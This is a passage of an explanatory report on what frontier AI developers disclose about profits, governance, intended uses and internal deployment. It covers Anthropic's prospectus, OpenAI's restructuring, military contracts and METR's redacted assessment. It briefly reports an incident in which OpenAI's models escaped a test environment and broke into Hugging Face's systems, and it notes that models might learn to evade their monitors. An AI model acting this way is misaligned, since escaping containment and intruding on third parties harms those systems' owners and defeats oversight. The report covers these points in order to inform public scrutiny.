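The simplest reply to both critics is that a prospectus exists to inform investors, and the company can be sued if it gets the facts wrong. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care to check the statement.

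This makes the financial figures more trustworthy than a leak or a press release. But it makes the risk factors less useful, because a company is safer if it warns about everything. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a very long list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of candor. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, calls most S-1s repetitive boilerplate, though he says some parts still matter.

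Liability also discourages predictions. US law gives listed companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but the statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. This may help explain why the passages about society are so general. Anthropic wrote that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialization or electricity did, and that it could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society. It gave no dates or numbers for either claim. A forecast of how many office jobs will disappear by 2030 would be far more useful to a college or a labor ministry, but shareholders could sue if it proved wrong.

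The reply is convincing as a defense of Anthropic's lawyers, but it doesn't answer Chakravorti's main point that nobody has to write the equivalent document for the public. Investors can do little with what they read except buy or sell, because Anthropic's founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes.

Still, disclosures made for investors also benefit other people. Anthropic revealed, for example, that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information from it in October about privacy, consumer protection and product safety. Such an inquiry matters as much to Anthropic's users as to its shareholders, though Franzen notes that it doesn't establish any wrongdoing.

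### Listing documents from other developers

Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, published this kind of document before Anthropic did. They listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their documents showed much smaller businesses than Anthropic's, with much larger losses for their size. Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and lost almost 3 billion yuan, more than nine times its revenue. About 70 percent of its research spending went to computing power. MiniMax had revenue of about $30 million in 2024 and lost $465 million. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent more than twice its revenue on computing power for training models.

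Like Anthropic's, part of MiniMax's net loss came from revaluing investors' claims as the company became more valuable, so the loss overstates how fast MiniMax was spending money. Heavy computing costs may not be permanent. Anthropic's were 160 percent of revenue as recently as 2025, before revenue overtook them.

A company's prospectus, like Microsoft's accounts, can also inform the public about a private company that has disclosed nothing itself. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's largest known contract from a competitor's S-1 before Anthropic filed its own, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt by the investment marketplace Augment to reconstruct the filing from public information. The competitor was apparently SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went through the same filing process earlier in 2026. Kahn lists SpaceXAI among the companies that supply Anthropic with computing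 power.

Anthropic's filings are the most detailed of these documents on the business of a frontier developer. They cover the four kinds of information unevenly:

| Kind of information | Form S-1, October 26 | Amendments, November |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | 80% of revenue from charging for use; many customers can leave at short notice | Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between quarters |
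| Finances | Results to June 30; total computing commitments left blank | Third-quarter results; commitments of about $895.4 billion |
| Intended uses | Millions of agents working independently for weeks; AI that helps build its successors | AI progress has met Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| Effects on society | Broad claims about economic change, concentrated power and catastrophe | Warning that AI-driven progress may be speeding up sharply |

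## What have companies said about profit and public mission?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they exist to benefit humanity, and both have raised money from investors who expect a return. Outsiders need to know who receives the profits and who can put the mission ahead of profit in order to judge how these aims fit together. The companies have explained some of this, and much of the rest has come from state officials, a trial and leaks to reporters.

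### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its published charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, to pay for its research. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

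OpenAI said later investors would have lower caps, but it has never disclosed the full details. Outsiders therefore knew that investors' returns were capped but could not work out how much profit OpenAI would have to make before the nonprofit benefited.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run its business while the nonprofit concentrated on charity in areas such as health care and education. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would keep the nonprofit in control but remove the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the nonprofit would exchange its existing financial interest for a "substantial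 equity stake".

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who had opposed the original plan, puts the nonprofit's stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion.

Whether the public gained or lost from this exchange depends on the undisclosed caps. As a hypothetical example, suppose the caps had let investors and employees take the first $500 billion of profits, with the nonprofit receiving the rest. The table leaves out the nonprofit's small direct stake under the old structure.

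| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $2,000 billion | $1,500 billion | $520 billion |

On these numbers, the stake leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is moderately successful but much worse off if it becomes enormously profitable, the case the caps were meant for. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake implies a valuation of $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

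Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. That seems right, although any large stake in OpenAI would create some of the same incentive.

### What the attorneys general made public

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Both states published the conditions on which they agreed not to object, in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important are:

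- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets.
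- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

On other matters, such as prices and lobbying, the directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. Both documents give the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors, but neither calls its power to remove them "sole". Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

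The public has not seen the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its right of approval. OpenAI doesn't have to publish it, but has to give it to California's attorney general, who can check it. According to California's agreement, the attorney general relied solely on what OpenAI provided. Delaware hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, but its announcement did not include a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

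The two boards have mostly the same members. At first, only one director, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline the states had set. The other nine directors sit on both boards, so they have to protect the mission in one role and balance it against profit in the other.

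The campaigners also accuse OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement. US charities summarize their mission in their annual tax returns, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's summaries from 2016 to 2024. Willison notes that the tax authority can use this wording to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. But California's agreement preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a shorter summary on a tax form doesn't by itself breach the agreement.

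### The open letter of August 2025

While the states were still negotiating, more than 100 AI experts, former OpenAI employees, public figures and civil society groups signed an open letter asking OpenAI for more transparency, the advocacy group Encode (2025) announced. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. According to Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*, they made seven demands, including that OpenAI say whether it would keep its legal duty to put humanity before profit.

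Not For Private Gain, whose lead authors helped organize the letter, had already pressed related concerns with the attorneys general. The Decoder lists them, including who would control AGI and whether OpenAI would keep the pledge in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The restructuring answered most of these questions at least in part:

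| Question | Answer since October 2025 | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company put its mission before profit? | Yes on safety and security, otherwise no | How it defines a safety or security issue |
| Does the nonprofit keep control? | It appoints directors and can halt releases | The contract that sets out its right of approval |
| Do profits above a cap still go to the nonprofit? | No | Details of the old caps and the size of the warrant |
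| Will the nonprofit govern AGI? | Only through its general powers over directors and safety | |
| Does the pledge to assist a rival still stand? | Yes, as part of the published charter | How it would carry out the pledge |

The clearest answers came in the states' conditions at the end of October, when the signatories could no longer influence the outcome. The pledge is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did not include it in the new company's certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, including it there is necessary to make it legally binding.

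### Microsoft's contract and the $100 billion definition

OpenAI used to tell the public that its license to Microsoft excluded AGI, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached it. This sounded like an important safeguard, because Microsoft would have no right to AGI however much it invested.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither company had told the public about the definition.

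Under the charter's definition, the board could have withheld a system from Microsoft as soon as it outperformed people at most work, whereas the contract's definition would have let Microsoft keep using it until OpenAI was able to earn its early investors their full return. OpenAI still loses billions of dollars a quarter, so that might take many years.

Microsoft had a reasonable motive for wanting a financial test for AGI. Without one, OpenAI's board would have decided when Microsoft's rights ended, and could have declared AGI early to escape the contract. But this doesn't explain why the companies left the public to learn about the test from a leak, since a rival would have gained little from knowing the definition.

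The agreement that the companies announced in October 2025 changed the terms:

- An independent panel of experts has to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last until 2032 and include models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first, as Fortune (2025) reports.
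- Microsoft has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Under that agreement, AGI still affected Microsoft's access to research and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but no longer stopped Microsoft from using the most advanced models. Not For Private Gain presents this change as a loss because, under the old terms, OpenAI could still have chosen not to sell AGI at all. The panel is an improvement on a secret threshold, but the companies did not announce what test it would apply.

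### What Musk's lawsuit added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, sued the company and two of its other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He accused them of breaching the nonprofit's charitable trust and enriching themselves. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to conclude unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury therefore didn't decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

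Fortune (2026) reports that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims as untimely, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court never decided whether OpenAI kept its promises to the public.

The trial still gave outsiders useful sworn testimony about how the nonprofit uses its powers. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had at least tried to do so in November 2023, when it briefly removed Altman as chief executive. Kolter later testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others.

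Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee stepped in. It also quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the public benefit corporation the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description seems to conflict with the states' conditions, which give the nonprofit final authority on safety.

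An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 made the lack of detail more serious. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

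Documents from the lawsuit also revealed executives' financial interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo held shares.

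The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. A stake in a supplier doesn't prove that an executive influenced a contract or that OpenAI paid too much. Outsiders would need to know who took part in each decision to judge either claim, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

A public offering would force OpenAI to disclose more, since SEC rules require a prospectus to describe transactions above $120,000 in which directors or executives have a material interest. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, has asked the SEC to ensure that OpenAI also discloses each of its governance risks. Its members argue in Fortune (2026) that investors need this information because OpenAI would be the first charity-controlled company to sell shares to the public.

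### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, so its profits belong to its stockholders. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission, and described the Trust publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large that majority would have to be.

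Anthropic's 2026 prospectus gave outsiders a different picture of who is in charge. The founders' special Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. In his reading, the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

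Someone who relied on the 2023 description would therefore have overestimated the Trust's power. The description may still have been accurate when Anthropic published it, since the company may have created the founders' share later, for the offering. The share could also help the mission by letting the founders refuse a profitable but dangerous product without fear that new shareholders will replace them. This protection depends on the founders' continued commitment to the mission.

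Outsiders have less legal recourse against Anthropic than against OpenAI. An attorney general can sue OpenAI's nonprofit directors on the public's behalf if they neglect the mission. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and only stockholders can sue to enforce such a company's legal duty to balance profit with other interests. If the company is listed, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

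### What a public benefit report has to show

The statement that a Delaware public benefit corporation owes its stockholders at least every two years covers how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. It must include:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting that benefit and those interests;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
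- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
- an assessment of that success.

The company doesn't have to report every year or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. The Fletcher School's account of OpenAI's restructuring describes the report as annual and public, which is true of OpenAI only because of its agreements with the attorneys general. Delaware law alone would let Anthropic send its statement only to stockholders, although a listed company has so many that the press would probably soon get a copy.

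Critics often say that such reports describe effort rather than results. The law requires objective facts about success, but it lets the board choose what counts as success. Suppose the board of Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, makes investing in safety research an objective. Larkfield could then satisfy the law by reporting that it spent $200 million and truthfully saying that it met the objective. If the board had instead aimed to reduce serious failures among customers, Larkfield would have to count the failures to satisfy the law.

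Companies can partly defend reporting what they spend, because spending is easy to check and nobody can measure whether humanity is better off because Anthropic exists. But a company can also report useful facts that fall between its spending and its effect on humanity, such as how many serious incidents occurred and how often a safety committee delayed a release. A report with none of these would deserve the criticism.

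OpenAI's agreement with California sets a higher standard in one respect, because it requires OpenAI's reports to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, but it doesn't specify how to measure that progress. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to cover eight topics, including the committee's resources, its role in the Hugging Face incident and whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a public offering. Most of these concern how OpenAI governs itself, so even a report that covered them all might include little about whether the public had benefited. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026, a month before the first was due, and does not appear to have published one since.

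A company can also give up its public-benefit status. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. OpenAI could not change its mission as quietly, because its nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to any change.

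## What do developers say their systems are for?

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and xAI's is to understand the universe. A reader can't tell from either statement whether the company plans to sell software to insurers, show advertisements to students or help an army choose targets. Companies give more specific answers in other documents, but they write those documents mainly for other reasons and can change them at any time.

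### Where developers state a purpose

| Document | Main readers | What it shows about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Staff, investors, officials | The good the company hopes to do, usually without naming a product or customer |
| Model card or system card | Researchers, technical customers | Abilities and test results, sometimes with a short note on intended use |
| Acceptable use policy | Customers | Uses the company forbids or restricts |
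| Product announcement | Buyers, the press | Tasks and industries the company is trying to sell to now |

The model card seems the natural place to look. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a short document to accompany each AI model. They wanted developers to list the model's main intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Such a list is easy to write for a narrow model, such as one that detects smiles in photographs, but much harder for a general-purpose one.

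In the intended-use section of its card for Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025, Meta begins by stating that "Llama 4 is intended for commercial and research use in multiple languages." That description is broad enough to include tutoring a child, screening job applicants and replacing a call center. Meta adds that some versions are for "assistant-like chat" and for reasoning about images, and that illegal uses are out of scope. A reader can't tell which customers Meta had in mind or how closely it expected people to supervise the model. By comparison, a prescription drug's label names the condition the drug treats and the patients who should not take it.

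Developers know which industries their sales staff call and which abilities they paid to improve, even though they can reasonably say that a narrow list of uses would be wrong because they don't know everything people will do with a general-purpose model. OpenAI lost a point in the transparency index for not identifying the abilities it paid to improve in its o3 model.

Product announcements are often more revealing. When Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial services in July 2025, it described work that junior analysts do, such as market research and due diligence. But companies also use these announcements to advertise, so they rarely mention how many analysts a bank would still need.

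### Intended, permitted and actual use

Llama also shows how much a system's intended, permitted and actual uses can differ. Meta intended the models for commerce and research, and its acceptable use policy forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the army, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta called this use unauthorized, but it had little power to stop the researchers because anyone can download Llama and run it privately.

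Days later, Meta said it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. This changed the permitted uses of the existing models.

An acceptable use policy is weak evidence of what people do with a system or what the developer plans to sell. Changes to the policy are more informative. A company that removes a ban has probably found a customer for the formerly banned use, or expects to.

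### Military and intelligence work

OpenAI's usage policies once banned "military and warfare" uses outright. The company rewrote the policies on January 10, 2024 and dropped those words, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. In a note on the update, OpenAI said it was meant to make the rules clearer. The public learned of the removal two days later from The Intercept, a news site that had compared the versions.

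OpenAI then said some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and people had been unsure whether the old wording allowed such projects. This is a sensible reason to narrow a blanket ban, but it would have been more convincing if OpenAI had given it before a reporter asked.

The work soon went beyond securing software. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". In its own announcement, OpenAI gave examples such as health care for service members, data on military purchasing and cyber defense. Both descriptions may be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's would have thought the work was mostly administrative.

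Google made a more explicit promise and later withdrew it. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, Google replaced these principles with a general commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development amid global competition. Google announced the new principles but left journalists to point out which promises it had dropped.

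Anthropic, by contrast, refused to remove usage restrictions at the Pentagon's request in a 2026 dispute. It had sought government work for some time. In 2024 it created exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, and in 2025 it signed its own Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

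Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. He said that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, saying that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defense.

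The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. The disagreement was therefore largely about who sets the limits. Anthropic's two bans would have barely restricted the Pentagon if the law already forbids everything the company feared. But if the law permits some of it, "all lawful purposes" covers much more than most citizens would guess from the phrase.

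Outsiders followed the negotiations mostly through leaks until late February, when both sides made public statements and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it had kept similar limits and published some of the contract's wording. Because this wording was public, critics could complain that it relied heavily on existing law, and OpenAI added stronger terms on domestic surveillance a few days later.

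Much less is public about how the military uses the models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether this was true. Even after Trump's order, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the company's models in June as increasingly central to US national security.

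### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a last resort. That December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the *Financial Times* that the company was considering ads. She then said in a statement that it had no active plans for them.

By the following spring, advertising was probably part of OpenAI's financial plan. The Information reported in April 2025 that the company's internal forecasts included $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization", or revenue from people who don't pay for ChatGPT. That phrase could cover commissions on purchases as well as ads. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States, and the tests began the next month with adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Investors who saw the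 forecasts had at least nine months' more notice than users.

OpenAI justified ads by saying they would let more people use its tools with fewer limits. This makes sense, since most users pay nothing and every answer costs the company money. It also promised to label ads clearly, keep them from influencing answers and keep conversations private from advertisers.

Outsiders can roughly test the promise about answers by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. They can't test OpenAI's further promise that it does not optimize ChatGPT for the time people spend on it, because only the company sees its internal targets. The public had learned of one such target from *The New York Times*, which reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. That target doesn't contradict the promise, because it concerns the number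 of daily users rather than the time they spend.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, on the grounds that advertising would give it a reason to steer conversations. It did not rule out changing this policy, but said it would explain its reasons if it did. A company that earns most of its revenue from businesses loses little by forgoing ads, so the promise would mean more from one with hundreds of millions of free users.

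### Companions and sexual content

OpenAI had hinted at adult content long before it announced any. In May 2024 it published a first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In a note in the draft, the company said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica and similar material in suitable settings. In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman for an example of putting the world's interests ahead of winning, and he replied that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT.

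Two months later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, that it now had better tools to protect them, and that it wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He had not strictly contradicted himself, because an erotic story is a different product from an avatar that acts as a girlfriend. But he also said that ChatGPT would be able to act like a friend if users wanted that, so it was unclear which product OpenAI had in mind.

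OpenAI missed the December date. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely and wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first. Because OpenAI had published the plan, critics, including some of its own advisers, had time to object before anyone could use the product.

xAI gave the public no such chance. It added animated companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, including a flirtatious character called Ani, and people learned of them when they appeared in the app. Nobody could have predicted Ani from a mission to understand the universe.

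In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages on how the company's chatbots could behave. The rules had allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and said it had removed them after Reuters asked. But according to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Parents would not normally find such rules in an acceptable use policy, which tells customers how to behave. They would have needed to see the instructions Meta gave its own staff and contractors, which are closer to the Model Spec that OpenAI voluntarily publishes.

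### Why automating research is also a business plan

Some of the most valuable uses of a frontier model are inside the company that developed it, where staff use it to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model. This is a technical goal, but it also affects how the company makes money, because the company could sell the same computing power instead of using it for research.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier sections, could finish its next model in six months. If it diverts some of its computers from customers to AI research agents, it loses $300 million in profit each month but finishes in four months. The new model will add $1 billion a month to profits. Larkfield gives up $1.2 billion over the four months and gains $2 billion by launching two months early, for a net gain of $800 million. If the new model also speeds up work on its successor, the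 gain is larger.

Larkfield's customers might notice only slower service or tighter limits. Its investors and anyone worried about AI developing too fast for people to control would want to know how the company divides its computers. Anthropic has an especially clear commercial reason to speed up research because its customers quickly abandon older models.

Companies do publish some figures about this. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, collect several:

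- Anthropic's models write more than 80 percent of the code that the company adds to its codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025.
- AI leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work.
- At OpenAI, the number of days' work that agents do for each researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026.

These figures show the direction of change better than its importance. OpenAI's growth rate is hard to interpret without a starting figure, and a model can write most of a company's code while people still make the important decisions. Outsiders know little about the rest of the effort. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described an October report on self-improving AI as a rare look at how companies are trying to build the technology while warning of its dangers.

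### What could developers disclose about internal use?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Other researchers usually define an internally deployed model as one that only its developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as research, safety testing or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. Their definition seems better for this purpose because selling a model doesn't make it less influential inside the company.

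They sort the information into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of computing power used to run them | Rivals learn the research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of the training system's code human experts review | Rivals learn how the company works, and the public may object |
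| Safety mitigations | How staff monitor the models; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behavior | The company exposes weak procedures, or avoids looking for them |

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. Charnock and colleagues also considered putting the information in system cards, which would be less work. But companies publish system cards when they release models, so uses unrelated to a release might go unreported.

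They also suggest starting with four disclosures, because these would help outsiders most with little burden on companies: which worrying behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the training system's code human experts review. These disclosures are sensible priorities for safety, but they would tell outsiders less about the business because they leave out the share of computing power that goes to internal work, the figure Larkfield's investors would want most.

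Some developers already publish some of this information. Anthropic has said that it spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview for alignment problems before letting staff use it widely, and that staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from it. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Charnock and colleagues take such examples as proof that disclosure is feasible. That is a fair conclusion about the kinds of facts companies have chosen to share, but the examples show little about whether it is feasible to disclose the facts they have withheld.

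They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check the reports. Nobody outside a company can test a model it hasn't released, so a developer could understate what the model does. They propose giving independent evaluators more access, which Anthropic tried in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic gave it internal data and documents so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

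A twofold speed-up is compatible with the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported, because research also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when programmers work faster.

The public can read METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right on a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

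The reason for the redactions is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, describing the method would help its competitors, and many people who worry about AI would not want them to have it. The same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the redacted passages.

Seeing the evidence might not settle the question either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. That is another reason for more people to examine it, since other experts might interpret the ambiguous data differently than METR's staff did.

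Readers who see only the public version of a report can miss how uncertain the company is, as an earlier case shows. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

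The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, but a reader would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something comfortably lower. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

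Anthropic had relied on private evidence before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February report also depended substantially on non-public material, including a staff survey and internal tests of research ability. In that case, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called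 this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. This seems right unless Anthropic doubts the committee can keep a secret, a concern White did not raise in the letter. Byrne also wrote that the company's reasoning added to his worry that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

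Anthropic may need to share this kind of evidence if it gets the laws it has asked for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation. According to White's letter, one of them is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. No government could enforce that limit without measuring how fast the systems are improving.

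### Models that customers may never use

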